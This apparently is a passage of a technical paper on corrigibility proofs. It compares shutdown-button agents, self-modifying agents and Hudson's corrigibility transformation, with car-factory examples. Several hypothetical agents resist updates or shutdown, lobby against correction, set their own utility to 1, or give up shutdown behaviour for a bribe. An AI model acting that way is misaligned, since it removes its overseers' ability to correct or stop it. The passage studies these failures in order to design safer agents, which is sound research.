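$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(Rx_{t-1},a_t,Rx_t)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(R_Sx_{t-1},a_t,R_Sx_t)$$

Every history without a loss is therefore equally likely with either agent. If we add up the histories in which $E$ occurs, we find that "$E$ and no loss" has the same probability for both. If we add up all of them, we find that a loss is equally likely for both. These are the two conditions in Shoup's version for separate processes. $\square$

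If the chance of losing the utility function is 0.001 per step, the probability of a loss within 100 steps is $1-0.999^{100}\approx0.095$. The probability of any event in those 100 steps, such as a full day's production or a fire, therefore differs by at most about 0.095 between the two agents.

The memory fault shows how close the true difference can come to this limit. Suppose the factory runs forever, the agent chooses between $e$ and $d$ in every step, and the fault occurs with probability 0.001 after each $e$. Always choosing $e$ is worth $10/(1-0.9\times0.999)\approx99.1$ to the $R_S$-agent, and always choosing $d$ is worth 90. It therefore chooses $e$ throughout, like the $R$-agent, and the premise holds. The $R$-agent's factory never stands idle, while the $R_S$-agent's factory stands idle at some point in the first 100 steps with probability $1-0.999^{99}\approx0.094$. The exponent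 is 99 because a fault in step 100 would only stop production in step 101.

### The difference in value

To know how much reward is at stake, we need a limit on the total discounted reward an agent can receive, as well as the bound on probabilities. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, analyse learning agents whose rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can be worth more than $1/(1-\gamma)$. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the limit is $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.

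Let $\tau$ be the step at the end of which an agent is first in a lost state. Score both agents by $R_S$, and let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the values they achieve. Under the same premises as before,

$$|V_1-V_2|\le\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,E\big[\gamma^{\tau-1}\big]$$

The rewards before step $\tau$ come from histories without a loss, so they have the same expected value for both agents. The rewards from step $\tau$ onwards can differ completely, but seen from the start they are worth between 0 and $\gamma^{\tau-1}R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ to either agent. The expected values of these later rewards therefore differ by at most the amount on the right. $\square$

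If the loss chance is $q$ in every step, then

$$E[\gamma^{\tau-1}]=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-q)^{t-1}q\,\gamma^{t-1}=\frac{q}{1-\gamma(1-q)}$$

For $q=0.001$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this is about 0.0099. With $R_{\max}=10$, an agent can earn at most 100, so the values differ by at most 0.99. In the fault example, the $R$-agent earns 100 and the $R_S$-agent about 99.1, a difference of 0.89. The bound is slightly higher because it allows for lost production in the step when the fault occurs, whereas this fault takes effect one step later.

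A limit of 10 assumes that a changed agent can do nothing worse than stop. If it can build petrol cars, which $R_S$ scores at −20 per step, the range of rewards is 30 wide and the bound, which depends on that width, rises to about 2.97. Large penalties make the bound useless. For example, Holtman's safety term $g$ can subtract 10,000 in a single step. If the score includes $g$, the range before the press is 10,020 wide and the bound is about 993, although endless petrol production is worth only 200.

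The same reasoning applies to an agent that is still learning, with reaching an unexplored state taking the place of losing the reward function. If the agent's model of the world is correct only in the states it has explored, its error in estimating a plan's value is at most $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ times the probability that the plan ever leads outside those states.

### Comparison with an agent that can't lose its function

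So far, both agents have been equally likely to lose their utility functions. People might prefer to compare an agent with one that can't lose its function, such as the agent with a "Platonic" reward function. Shoup's version for separate processes doesn't cover this case because it requires both failures to be equally likely.

The coupling inequality does cover it. Roch (2023), in *Coupling*, defines a coupling of two random outcomes as a joint experiment that produces both of them, each with its original probabilities. The experiment can link the outcomes in any way, for example by using the same dice for both. If it produces $X$ and $Y$, then for every event $A$

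$$|P(X\in A)-P(Y\in A)|\le P(X\neq Y)$$

This holds because whenever $X=Y$, either both outcomes belong to $A$ or neither does.

We can couple the history of an $R_S$-agent that might lose its function with the history of a Platonic agent that pursues $R_S$. Suppose they choose the same action whenever the first agent is intact, and that for all $x$, $a$ and $y$

$$p(R_Sx,a,R_Sy)\le p_x(x,a,y)$$

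This means that the risk of loss can make ordinary results less likely but not more likely. In each step, we let both agents move to the same surroundings $y$ with probability $p(R_Sx,a,R_Sy)$. The remaining probability is the chance that the $R_S$-agent loses its function. In that case, we draw each agent's next state separately from what remains of its own probabilities, and the agents continue independently. Each agent's history then has the right probabilities, and the histories can differ only after a loss. Both bounds therefore hold when we use the $R_S$-agent's own chance of loss, and the figures 0.095 and 0.99 stay the same.

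These bounds cover the worst case, so the true difference may be smaller. It would be zero, for example, if a scrambled agent kept building electric cars exactly as before. Roch proves that when there are finitely many outcomes, some coupling gives the exact maximum difference. Finding that coupling would require knowing how changed agents behave, while the simpler coupling requires only the probability that they change.

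### Making sure the agents act alike before a loss

Without the premise, the bounds can be badly wrong. At a fault chance of 0.02, the $R_S$-agent in the endless factory chooses $d$ in every step and the $R$-agent chooses $e$. The probability that the factory earns the full 10 in the first step is 1 with the $R$-agent and 0 with the $R_S$-agent. This difference of 1 is at least fifty times the bound, because the probability of a loss in that step is at most 0.02.

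A small enough loss chance can guarantee the premise, because the bound on values supplies a figure for the $\varepsilon$ in the earlier $2\varepsilon$ condition. Take a universe with a last time step in which the press is in the past, (C2) and (C3) hold, and rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. Suppose that in intact states no action carries a loss chance above $q$. Set

$$\varepsilon=\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{q}{1-\gamma(1-q)}$$

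If the $R$-agent's best action leads every other action by more than $2\varepsilon$ in every intact state, then the $R_S$-agent chooses the same action in every intact state.

The proof works backwards from the last step. Assume that the agents choose alike in all later intact states. The bound on values then applies to whatever follows an action, so the agents' values for that action differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and the $2\varepsilon$ condition gives the same choice. $\square$

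With the earlier figures, the result applies only if the best action leads by more than 1.98. For the $R$-agent in the fault example, $e$ leads $d$ by only 1, so the result doesn't apply, even though the agents agree. It would apply if the probability of loss were 0.0005 or less. The condition is stricter than these agents need because it covers every possible kind of loss.

Before the press, a proof would also have to limit what losses can do to the correction term $f_c$.

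### Losses that aren't accidents

A loss chance of 0.001 is reasonable for failing hardware but not for a bribe, because the agent itself decides whether to accept the bribe and lose its function. When the Bribal Cat offers six petrol cars at a lobbying power of 0.6, the $R$-agent gives up its function in step 3 with certainty. From then on, the bound on the difference in probabilities is 1, which is uninformative because no two probabilities can differ by more than 1. A long record without losses doesn't show that the chance of loss is small if nobody has yet offered the agent a large enough bribe.

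Cryptographers try to prove that failure is unlikely against every attacker with limited resources. Bellare and Rogaway use their lemma in this way to study triple encryption, in which a cipher encrypts each message three times with different keys. They show that, for an idealised cipher with the key and block sizes of the older DES cipher, an attacker needs about $2^{78}$ queries to gain a large advantage. A similar result for agents would limit the chance of loss against every attacker with given resources. For example, Holtman's agent with a penalty of 10,000 refuses the Cat's offer of 5,004 cars. If bribes were the only danger, its chance of loss would be no greater than the chance that somebody offers more than 5,004 cars.

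No budget helps against the Unstoppable Weasel. If it is certain to arrive in step 50, the probability of a loss is 0 through step 49 and 1 from step 50 on. Yet the bound on values is only $100\times0.9^{49}\approx0.57$, lower than the bound of 0.99 for the rare fault. Because of discounting, the agent gives almost no weight to anything after step 50, including whatever the scrambled agent does to people.

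In the case of the rare fault too, the bound on probabilities rises over 1,000 steps, from 0.095 to about 0.63, while the bound on values stays at 0.99. The bound on probabilities is more relevant to someone who has to live near the factory for all those steps.

Even a small probability can be too much if the harm is great. Strehl and colleagues judge a learning agent by how many steps it spends with a policy worth noticeably less than the best one. They don't limit how badly it acts in those steps, but their rewards can't fall below zero, whereas harm to people has no such limit. If a scrambled agent could cause a fatal accident that the comparison agent never would, a bound of 0.095 allows an almost one in ten chance of that accident within 100 steps.

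### Measuring distance and grading guarantees

The loss bounds treat every loss as total, so a fault that lowers production from 10 to 9.9 counts as much as one that shuts down the factory. Bisimulation metrics, which Norm Ferns and colleagues developed for decision processes, can distinguish these faults. The distance between two states depends on how much their immediate rewards differ and how far apart their successor states are likely to be. If the distance is small, the best achievable values in the two states are close.

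For the fault that lowers production to 9.9, the true difference in value is about 0.009, while the loss bound is still 0.99. A distance of this kind could be much closer to the true difference. But the usual metrics compare the best that an agent could achieve, and an agent with a changed utility function no longer aims for that. We would have to base the distance on the actions the agents actually take, and we would need to know the rewards and probabilities in every lost state, which the loss bounds do not require.

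Maurice Herlihy and Jeannette Wing studied a related problem in computer systems that must keep running when parts fail. They specify graceful degradation by listing the constraints that a system may rely on and stating what it still guarantees when some of them no longer hold. The table applies this idea to the $R$-agent and the $R_S$-agent after the press, in a factory with a last time step, rewards between 0 and 10, and a discount factor of 0.9.

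| Constraints that hold | What is guaranteed |
|---|---|
| (C1), (C2) and (C3) | Every history of the surroundings is equally likely with either agent |
| (C2), (C3), a loss chance of at most 0.001 for every action, and a lead of more than 1.98 for the best action | The agents choose the same action in every intact state, and the probability of any event in the first 100 steps differs by at most 0.095 |
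| Only (C2) and (C3) | The agents' formulas agree on branches without a loss, but their actions may differ from the first step |

Holtman left graceful degradation under attack as an open problem, although he thought the penalty for changing the function showed that general designs might be possible. The table gives a partial answer for accidental faults. But an attacker can choose which constraint to break. A sufficiently large bribe removes both (C1) and the limit on the chance of loss, so only the guarantee in the last row remains.

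## Judging a changed agent by the value it achieves

Under the bounds on loss, a changed agent counts as lost even if it behaves as well as before. We can instead use the original utility function to check whether the changed agent achieves as much as the original would have. Everitt and colleagues proved that a perfectly rational agent of the right kind only makes changes to itself that pass this test. Whether such an agent also keeps its shutdown behaviour depends on whether losing that behaviour would lower its score under the original function.

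### Agents that choose their own successors

In this model, every action has two parts, written $a_t=(\breve a_t,\pi_{t+1})$. The world action $\breve a_t$ affects the surroundings, and $\pi_{t+1}$ is the policy the agent will follow in the next step. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history. After each action the agent receives an observation, called a percept and written $e_t$. In a second version of the model, the agent chooses its next utility function $u_{t+1}$ instead of its next policy. The agent can make any such change at any time. Real agents can't do this much, so a guarantee for this agent also covers less capable ones.

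Utility functions here give each step a score between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later scores by a factor of $\gamma$ per step. For almost everything that follows, changing the utility function is just one way of changing the policy.

The main assumption is modification-independence. Let $h$ be a history and $\check h$ the same history without its record of self-modifications. A function $f$ is modification-independent if

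$$\check h=\check h'\ \Rightarrow\ f(h)=f(h')$$

Everitt and colleagues require every utility function, and the agent's beliefs about what it will observe, to be modification-independent. A change to the agent therefore affects its surroundings and its score only through what the successor does. Holtman's constraints (C2) and (C3) have a similar effect, but they apply only to steps in which the agent keeps its reward function, while modification-independence also applies to steps in which the function changes.

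### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

An agent that can change itself has to predict who will act in the future and decide whose utility function will score the results. Let $h'$ be the history $h$ after the action $a_t$ and the percept $e_t$. The model contains three ways of valuing an action:

$$\begin{aligned}Q^{\text{he},\pi}(h,a_t)&=E\big[u_{t+1}(\check h')+\gamma V^{\text{he},\pi}(h')\big]&&\text{(hedonistic)}\\Q_t^{\text{ig},\pi}(h,a_t)&=E\big[u_t(\check h')+\gamma V_t^{\text{ig},\pi}(h')\big]&&\text{(ignorant)}\\Q_t^{\text{re}}(h,a_t)&=E\big[u_t(\check h')+\gamma V_t^{\text{re},\pi_{t+1}}(h')\big]&&\text{(realistic)}\end{aligned}$$

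The hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function it will have at that step. The ignorant agent scores every step with its current utility function, but assumes its current policy will choose all its future actions. The realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but correctly predicts that its new policy will choose those actions. Holtman's $V(r_c,rx)$ works the same way as the realistic agent's calculation.

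Theorem 14 shows that, for a hedonistic agent, any policy that always switches to a utility function $u'$ that gives every history a score of 1 is optimal, whatever else the policy does. Every future step then counts 1, so the total is $1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest value possible. For example, a chess program might find a bug in its text interface and use it to set its own utility to 1. It would then have no reason to play well, and its only remaining task would be to stop anyone from changing the function back.

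Theorem 15 states that an ignorant agent gives the same value to two policies that differ only in the change they make to the agent at one step, because its formula never uses the policy that the change installs. The agent is therefore indifferent between keeping its policy and replacing it with a useless one, and it may damage its own circuits by accident.

**Theorem 16** is about realistic agents. If the initial policy $\pi_1$ is optimal by $u_1$, then at every step $t$ and for every sequence of percepts

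$$Q_1^{\text{re}}(h,\pi_t(h))=Q_1^{\text{re}}(h,\pi_1(h))$$

where $h$ is the history that the agent's successive policies have produced. The proof goes forward one step at a time:

1. The first action includes the choice of $\pi_2$. Since $\pi_1$ is optimal, no other first action has a higher value by $u_1$.
2. Suppose that $\pi_2$ would act worse than $\pi_1$ after some percept. It can't make up for this after another percept, because nothing does better than $\pi_1$.
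3. The model requires beliefs that give every percept some probability. Taking the same world action and keeping $\pi_1$ would therefore have had a higher value, which contradicts step 1.
4. So $\pi_2$ also acts optimally by $u_1$, and this includes its choice of $\pi_3$. The same argument then applies to $\pi_3$ and every later policy.

Step 3 needs modification-independence. Without it, installing $\pi_2$ could itself bring the agent something that it would not get by keeping $\pi_1$.

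### What "essentially non-modifying" means

Everitt and colleagues call such policies "essentially non-modifying". The agent may change its policy or utility function any number of times, but on every history that arises, the successor's action is worth as much under $u_1$ as the action $\pi_1$ would have chosen. The successor's actions can be arbitrarily bad on histories that the agent's own choices rule out.

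Bill Hibbard had earlier proved only that some optimal policy never modifies itself. This guarantee is weaker because it also holds for ignorant agents, which have other optimal policies that ruin them. Theorem 16 covers every optimal policy, so it holds however the agent chooses among them.

Two agents are weakly equivalent, or equal in value, if they have the same expected score under a fixed utility function. Unlike equality until failure, this relation is transitive, because it is an equality between numbers.

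Every successor has to be scored by the same function, though. Suppose a function $E$ gives 1 for any car, petrol or electric. An $R_N$-agent does as well as an $E$-agent when scored by $E$, since both build ten cars per step. But an $E$-agent that happens to build electric cars earns 10 per step instead of 20 when scored by $R_N$. If each agent in a chain of successors used its own function to approve the next, later agents could do worse by the first agent's function. Theorem 16 rules this out for perfectly rational agents, because it uses $u_1$ to evaluate every successor. It therefore covers the long series of harmless rewrites that Holtman avoided by making his agent prefer actions in $dntu(x)$.

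Equality in value also allows useful self-modifications that exact equality forbids, such as rewriting a program to calculate faster without changing its behavior. The constraint (C1) rules these out, and a penalty for any change discourages them.

Two agents can be equal in value and still differ in ways the scorer ignores. Suppose the factory can build ten petrol cars cleanly, or build them and dump the waste in a river. $R_N$ only counts cars, so both methods earn 20. An agent that switches from one method to the other is equal in value to its predecessor, even though the switch affects people living by the river. Exact equality, by contrast, requires each history of the surroundings to be as likely under one agent as under the other.

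### Changes that the model excludes

This model includes only changes that the agent makes to itself. A footnote excludes changes by anyone else, such as a creator who restores the old utility function, and refers to work by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in which the environment can change the agent. The model therefore leaves out the Unstoppable Weasel, the memory fault and authorised corrections.

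The Bribal Cat delivers cars only if the agent changes its utility function. This breaks modification-independence, so Theorem 16 doesn't rule out the sale. An agent can have other reasons to change its goals when others can react to them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) points out that an agent might change its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be more willing to make deals with it.

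The theorem also doesn't cover two of Holtman's own functions, because neither is modification-independent. His $R'$ subtracts 10,000 for any change, and the score from $f_{cT}$ depends on which function is in the agent's memory.

Comparing values can still be useful when a change is forced, although no theorem then guarantees that the values are equal. The fault that lowers production from 10 to 9.9 per step loses $0.1/(1-0.9)=1$ in value, counted from when it occurs, while a fault that stops production loses 100.

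### Which rewrites are material

Holtman uses nearly the same idea in his term "materially different". A new reward function is materially different from the original if a successor using it would choose actions that no longer maximise the value of the original function. This is why his simulated agent was indifferent to a rewrite at step 3 that valued an electric car at 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 in $R_N$, but refused rewrites that valued it at 2.0, 2.5 or 3.0.

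At 2.5, for example, the successor builds electric cars in steps 4, 5 and 6. It earns 10 instead of 20 in each of these steps by the original utility function, so the rewrite loses $9+8.1+7.29=24.39$, discounted to step 3.

At exactly 2.0, the successor is indifferent between the two kinds of car. The refusal in this case occurs because the simulator assumes that a successor with several equally good actions will take the one that scores worst by the original function, so the expected loss is again 24.39. If the successor were sure to choose petrol cars, the rewrite would be harmless.

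Whether a rewrite is material also depends on what else could happen. In a variation on Holtman's example, a breakdown could leave the factory able to build only 6 petrol cars per step, but still 10 electric ones. By the original function, petrol production would then be worth 12 and electric production 10. With the new value of 1.5 per electric car, the successor would value electric production at 15 and switch to it, losing 2 per step by the original function. An agent that gave the breakdown any probability would refuse the rewrite. The simulated agent is indifferent because it knows its universe perfectly, including that there will be no breakdown.

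### Why one agent gives up its shutdown behaviour and another protects it

Keeping the same goals can hurt corrigibility as well as help it. For example, Everitt and colleagues note that if $u_1$ is supposed to change as the agent learns what people value, a realistic agent will want to modify itself to stop learning. The agent will keep its shutdown behaviour only if the original function gives it a lower score for losing that behaviour.

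The 2015 utility function does not do this. Soares and colleagues define

$$v_N(a_1)=E[U_N\mid O\notin\text{Press};a_1],\qquad v_S(a_1)=E[U_S\mid O\in\text{Press};a_1]$$

Their Theorem 6 compares an action $a_1^*$ that does better by $v_N$ with an action $a_1^\#$ that does better by $v_S$:

$$\varepsilon=v_N(a_1^*)-v_N(a_1^\#)>0,\qquad \delta=v_S(a_1^\#)-v_S(a_1^*)>0$$

The agent prefers $a_1^*$ no matter how small $\varepsilon$ or how large $\delta$ is. This covers the 2015 agent's failure to make its machinery obey shutdown commands.

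We can see why by using values from the endless car factory. Suppose the agent can install machinery that stops when told to, with $v_N=200$ and $v_S=100$. Or it can install machinery that yields one extra petrol car now but goes on building petrol cars forever after the press, with $v_N=202$ and $v_S=-200$. The correction term is $v_N-v_S$, so the values after a press are

$$100+(200-100)=200\qquad\text{and}\qquad -200+(202+200)=202$$

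The unstoppable machinery scores 300 lower by $U_S$, but the agent also has 300 less subtracted, so the damage cancels and only the extra car affects the comparison.

Holtman proves the opposite for his agent with $f_c$, which, other things being equal, prefers to leave $R_S$ alone if the press has any chance of happening. Let $R_S^\Delta$ be a materially different version of $R_S$, and assume again that the changed agent satisfies its own versions of (C1), (C2) and (C3). In the state $x$ just after the press, the original function $R$ gives the two successors these values:

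$$\begin{aligned}\text{rewritten:}\quad & V_p(R_S,R_S^\Delta x)+V_p(R'_N,R'_Nx)-V_p(R_S,R_Sx)\\\text{unchanged:}\quad & V_p(R_S,R_Sx)+V_p(R'_N,R'_Nx)-V_p(R_S,R_Sx)\end{aligned}$$

Only the first term differs, and it is lower for the rewritten agent, which follows almost directly from the definition of a material difference. The correction term is the same in both lines, so it doesn't cancel the loss. In the endless factory, $f_c$ is 100. If the rewrite makes a petrol car worth 2 after the press, the successor builds petrol cars forever, which is worth −200 by $R_S$. The situation after the press is then worth $-200+100=-100$ by $R$, compared with 200 for the unchanged agent.

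The 2015 term subtracts what the agent will actually achieve by $U_S$ after its action, including any damage the action did, whereas $f_c$ subtracts what an agent with an intact copy of $R_S$ would achieve in the same surroundings. Rewriting the real agent's function doesn't affect this imaginary agent, so the real agent bears the whole loss. The calculation is possible only because the world state $rx$ separates the agent's function from everything else. It is also a counterfactual, which fits Holtman's later view that the 2015 design lacked one.

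This protection does not cover damage to the agent's surroundings. Machinery is part of $x$, so the imaginary $R_S$-agent would have the same unstoppable machinery as the real one. The subtracted value then falls along with the real value, as in the 2015 design. Theorem 6 therefore still applies to the agent with $f_c$ in such cases if there is no safety term.

Holtman's simulations of sub-agents are consistent with this. The agent can build a second assembly line for petrol cars, run by a sub-agent that either obeys a stop signal or ignores it. Both versions use the same resources, and the agent with $f_c$ and no safety term is indifferent between them. When Holtman adds the safety term, which penalises any state where an $R_S$-agent would achieve too little, the agent builds the version that obeys.

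Even the safety term depends on what $R_S$ measures. If the new line makes only petrol engines, $R_S$ counts no finished cars and subtracts nothing, so the simulated agents have no reason to include a stop signal. Holtman expects advanced agents to keep control of their sub-agents anyway, because they may later want to give those sub-agents other tasks.

Like the 2015 term, $f_{cT}$ cancels the damage that a changed successor does, so an agent with $f_{cT}$ would give up its shutdown behaviour in exchange for a single petrol car. In that example, a successor that obeys the button and one that ignores it have the same value under $R$, so this standard does not distinguish a corrigible successor from an incorrigible one.

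### How much the protection is worth

The agent with $f_c$ protects $R_S$ only in proportion to the chance that the button is pressed. Suppose the button has a 0.001 chance of being pressed at the end of this step and no chance after that. The rewrite that makes petrol cars worth 2 loses 300 if the button is pressed, so its expected loss now is $0.9\times0.001\times300=0.27$. The agent would therefore make the rewrite if doing so earned it one extra petrol car, worth 2.

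Soares and colleagues asked how much an agent should give up to preserve its shutdown behaviour. They rejected "at all costs", because such an agent might spend its resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. They also saw a conflict with desideratum 5 (D5), which asks the agent to maximise $U_N$ until the button is pressed. The agent with $f_c$ would give up at most 0.27 here. An $R'_N$-agent with no $R_S$ to protect would give up nothing, so the two can act differently whenever protection requires a sacrifice, and D5 can fail.

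### Agents that are only approximately rational

Theorem 16 assumes that the agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop this assumption and keep the rest of the model. They call an agent an $\varepsilon$-optimizer if the value of its chosen action is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If the agent is an $\varepsilon$-optimizer at the start, then on average over the histories that it may produce,

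$$E\big[Q(h,\pi_t(h))\big]\ \ge\ E\big[Q(h,\pi_1(h))\big]-\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

In the proof, a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ is discounted to $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at step 1. The agent's first choice, which determines its successors, loses at most $\varepsilon$, so $\delta$ is at most $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$. The other limit is the most that any agent can lose. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives Theorem 16 again.

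The permitted loss grows exponentially because a discounting agent gives little weight to distant steps. It can install a successor that will do great harm much later, and that choice can still be within $\varepsilon$ of the best one now. Tětek and colleagues construct an example that comes within a factor of $\gamma$ of the bound, so the bound could not be made much tighter.

By contrast, if the agent optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor, the bound on its loss stays the same over time. Judged by its own almost correct knowledge, such an agent makes no mistakes and so never chooses a successor that does worse. The table applies these bounds to the factory after the press, with $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 10, so the most an agent can lose is 100.

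| Imperfection | Largest loss at step 1 | At step 30 | At step 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses actions up to 0.1 below the best | 0.1 | 2.1 | 100 |
| Misjudges each step's reward by up to 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Misjudges probabilities by up to 0.01 | 16.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 |

The agent with imperfect choices has by far the best guarantee at first and none by step 67. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent will deteriorate this far. The deterioration is not a problem for someone who discounts the future as the agent does, since the whole loss is worth at most 0.1 at the start, but it matters to people who will still live with the agent at step 67. Telling the agent about its own imprecision may not help, because its reasoning about that imprecision would be subject to the same errors.

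Their model contains no shutdown button, but the definition of an $\varepsilon$-optimizer can also be applied to an agent that has one. With a 0.001 chance of a press, the agent with $f_c$ loses only 0.27 by rewriting $R_S$. If its choices are accurate only to within 0.3, it may make the rewrite without any bribe, and Holtman's tie-breaking rule doesn't prevent this because the two actions are not tied. With a 0.01 chance of a press, the agent would lose 2.7, so with the same accuracy it would have to refuse the rewrite.

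## How other corrigibility results compare agents

Several other proofs about corrigible agents also work by comparison. They differ in what they compare, whether they assume the agent keeps its goal, and how much of the result still holds if it doesn't. Some cannot describe an agent that has lost its goal, and others end the comparison when a goal changes.

### Agents that match in the long run

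*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, is about agents that learn from experience while people occasionally interrupt them. Such an agent might learn to avoid interruptions or to seek them. Orseau and Armstrong compare its behaviour with the best behaviour in a world without interruptions, and require the two to match only in the limit, as the agent keeps learning. Hudson describes the result as a corrigible policy, not a corrigible reward function. The agent pursues its original goal until it receives a shutdown signal, then shuts down.

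Matching in the limit is a weak requirement. An agent could lobby against interruptions for its first million steps and still meet it, as long as it eventually stopped.

As Hudson points out, the result also requires a world state that includes neither the agent nor the shutdown signals, so nothing in the model can damage the agent's goal. Adding a chance of loss would leave little of the guarantee, because it describes behavior in the limit, by which point the agent would almost certainly have lost its goal. For example, if an agent loses its goal with probability 0.001 in each step, the probability that it still has the goal after 10,000 steps is $0.999^{10{,}000}\approx0.00005$.

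### A reward function with a replaceable part

Holtman's agent with an input terminal has one reward function inside another. The inner one, the payload function, scores what people currently want, and authorised people can replace it through the terminal. The outer one, the container function, turns the payload function into the agent's actual reward.

Holtman writes the world state as $ipx$, where $i$ is the payload function that the terminal is sending now, $p$ is the one it sent a step earlier, and $x$ is everything else. The container function is

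$$R_{\text{sl}}(ipx,i'p'x')=i(x,x')+V_{[p]}(ipx)-V_{[i]}(ipx)$$

Here $V_{[p]}(ipx)$ is the value, scored by $p$, that an agent would achieve from this state if it kept $p$ forever. As long as nobody changes the payload function, $i=p$ and the last two terms cancel.

In the endless car factory, suppose people replace the petrol function with the electric one. The agent's future is then worth 100 by the new function, and the balancing terms add $200-100$, so the total is 200, the same as without the update. If people later restore the petrol function, the future is worth 200 and the balancing terms add $100-200$, so the total is 100, which is what the agent would have expected from electric cars. The agent therefore has no reason to prevent either update. Holtman uses such a reversal to show that the design makes the agent safer but does not make the whole world safer, since the people may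 be making a mistake.

In symbols, Holtman's theorem that this agent acts like one that will keep its current payload function forever is

$$\pi^*_{\text{sl}}(ipx)=\pi^*_{[i]}(ipx)$$

This is exact equality, and it holds through any number of authorised updates. It needs one constraint, that the terminal always reports the previous payload function correctly:

$$P(i'p'x'\mid ipx,a)>0\ \Rightarrow\ p'=i$$

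Holtman calls this constraint (C1) as well, but it has nothing to do with the preservation constraint in his earlier proofs.

This part of the mathematics does not cover utility preservation, because the container function is a fixed part of the model and no world state describes an agent without it. Holtman intends the function to stay the same for the agent's whole life, and he refers to his earlier paper for the agent's incentive to protect it. He still lists attacks, bribes and blackmail among the remaining concerns.

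Without the balancing terms in the container function, the agent would lobby against updates, like the factory agent without a correction term. A fault in the terminal could be worse. Suppose the agent can switch both signals at once to a payload function that gives 1,000 per step (this example is not in Holtman's paper). Since $i=p$, the balancing terms cancel, and the agent's future is worth 10,000 instead of 200. The agent would then have a very strong incentive to cause this fault. With a working terminal, it would gain nothing from the same upload.

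Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the difference between the agent's plans and reality explicit. The agent models a planning world that deliberately differs from the real one, works out the best action there, and performs that action in the real world. If the planning world leaves out every way of losing the reward function, the agent can't foresee losing it.

This would restore exact equality in the two-step example of a memory fault, because neither agent would expect the fault. The bounds based on the probability of loss would then apply without any condition on how much better the best action is than the others. But the $R_S$-agent would no longer give up any production to protect its utility function.

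### Building a corrigible copy of a goal

Hudson's corrigibility transformation takes almost any goal $G$, meaning a reward function and a discount factor, and builds a corrigible goal $G_C$ from it. It works as follows:

1. Give the agent a free way to refuse updates. Each action now consists of a base action, such as building cars, and a choice to reject (0) or accept (1) any update that arrives through a designated channel.
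2. For each base action, calculate the value $Q_G(s,a_0)$ that it would have under $G$ if the agent rejected updates. This calculation treats the agent's future self as a $G$-agent.
3. Reward the agent with this value whether it rejects or accepts, and add a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting:

$$R_C(s,a_i,s')=Q_G(s,a_0)+\delta\cdot\mathbf{1}[i=1]$$

4. Set the discount factor to zero. The agent then maximises only its immediate reward, which already reflects the long-term consequences through $Q_G$.

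The first step lets the agent refuse without penalty so that it has no reason to spend resources on other kinds of resistance, such as disabling the button. The reward then removes the agent's reason to refuse.

The following table applies this to the endless car factory, with $\delta=1$. An update will replace the petrol goal with the electric one after the current step, unless the agent rejects the update or lobbies for a delay.

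| Action | Value under $G$ | Reward under $G_C$ |
|---|---|---|
| Build petrol cars, reject updates | $20+0.9\times200=200$ | 200 |
| Build petrol cars, accept updates | $20+0.9\times100=110$ | 201 |
| Lobby, reject updates | $18+0.9\times200=198$ | 198 |
| Lobby, accept updates | $18+0.9\times200=198$ | 199 |

The $G$-agent and the $G_C$-agent both build petrol cars, but the $G$-agent rejects the update and the $G_C$-agent accepts it. The $G_C$-agent loses 2 by lobbying, as does Holtman's agent with $f_c$.

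Hudson's definition of corrigibility compares two universes instead of two agents. A goal is corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same in a universe where authorised updates never took effect. The transformed goal meets this definition because its reward is already calculated as if updates will fail.

### Equal value until the first update signal

**Theorem 3.1** is Hudson's claim that the transformation does not reduce performance. Let $T$ mark the first time that somebody sends an update signal through a designated channel. Then

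$$V_{G,T}(s_G)=V_{G,T}(s_{G_C})$$

where both sides count the reward up to $T$ as scored by $G$, and both agents break ties between base actions in the same way. The proof gives more than equal value. The agents take the same base actions, so every history up to the signal is equally likely with either agent, apart from the goal in memory.

The comparison ends when an event occurs in the environment, not when one of the agents fails. An agent therefore can't become equivalent to every other agent by giving up its goal in the first step, as it can under equality until failure.

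After the signal, the $G$-agent rejects the update, while the $G_C$-agent adopts whatever goal people send. If people send an ordinary goal without transforming it first, the new agent may resist the next update.

The theorem relies on Condition 1, which requires that the same action has the same effect on the surroundings whichever goal the agent has, and that any third goal is equally likely to replace either agent's goal. Holtman's constraint (C3) is similar, but it covers only steps in which the agents keep their reward functions.

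Condition 1 also covers changes of goal, so the theorem can apply even if the goal doesn't survive. Suppose the Unstoppable Weasel arrives before any update signal and leaves the same scrambled goal in a $G$-agent as in a $G_C$-agent. The agents expect the same future before the attack and act alike after it, so their values up to the signal are still equal. But the memory fault changes two agents into two different agents, which violates Condition 1, so the theorem no longer applies.

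Hudson's paper does not include these consequences or the next one. The Bribal Cat offers the $G_C$-agent one extra petrol car if it replaces $G_C$ with the original goal $G$. The reward for accepting includes $22+0.9\times200=202$, compared with 200 for refusing, because the calculation already treats the agent's future self as a $G$-agent. The agent accepts, and from then on it rejects every update. A $G$-agent would accept the same offer, and Condition 1 holds. The theorem is thus true of an agent that gives up its corrigibility for one extra car, just as (DD5) is true of Holtman's agent with $f_{cT}$.

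Hudson notes a related limit of the transformation. It gives the agent no reason to avoid preventing updates when doing so uses no resources, so people should make sure that interfering with the update channel always uses some. The Cat, by contrast, spends resources to interfere.

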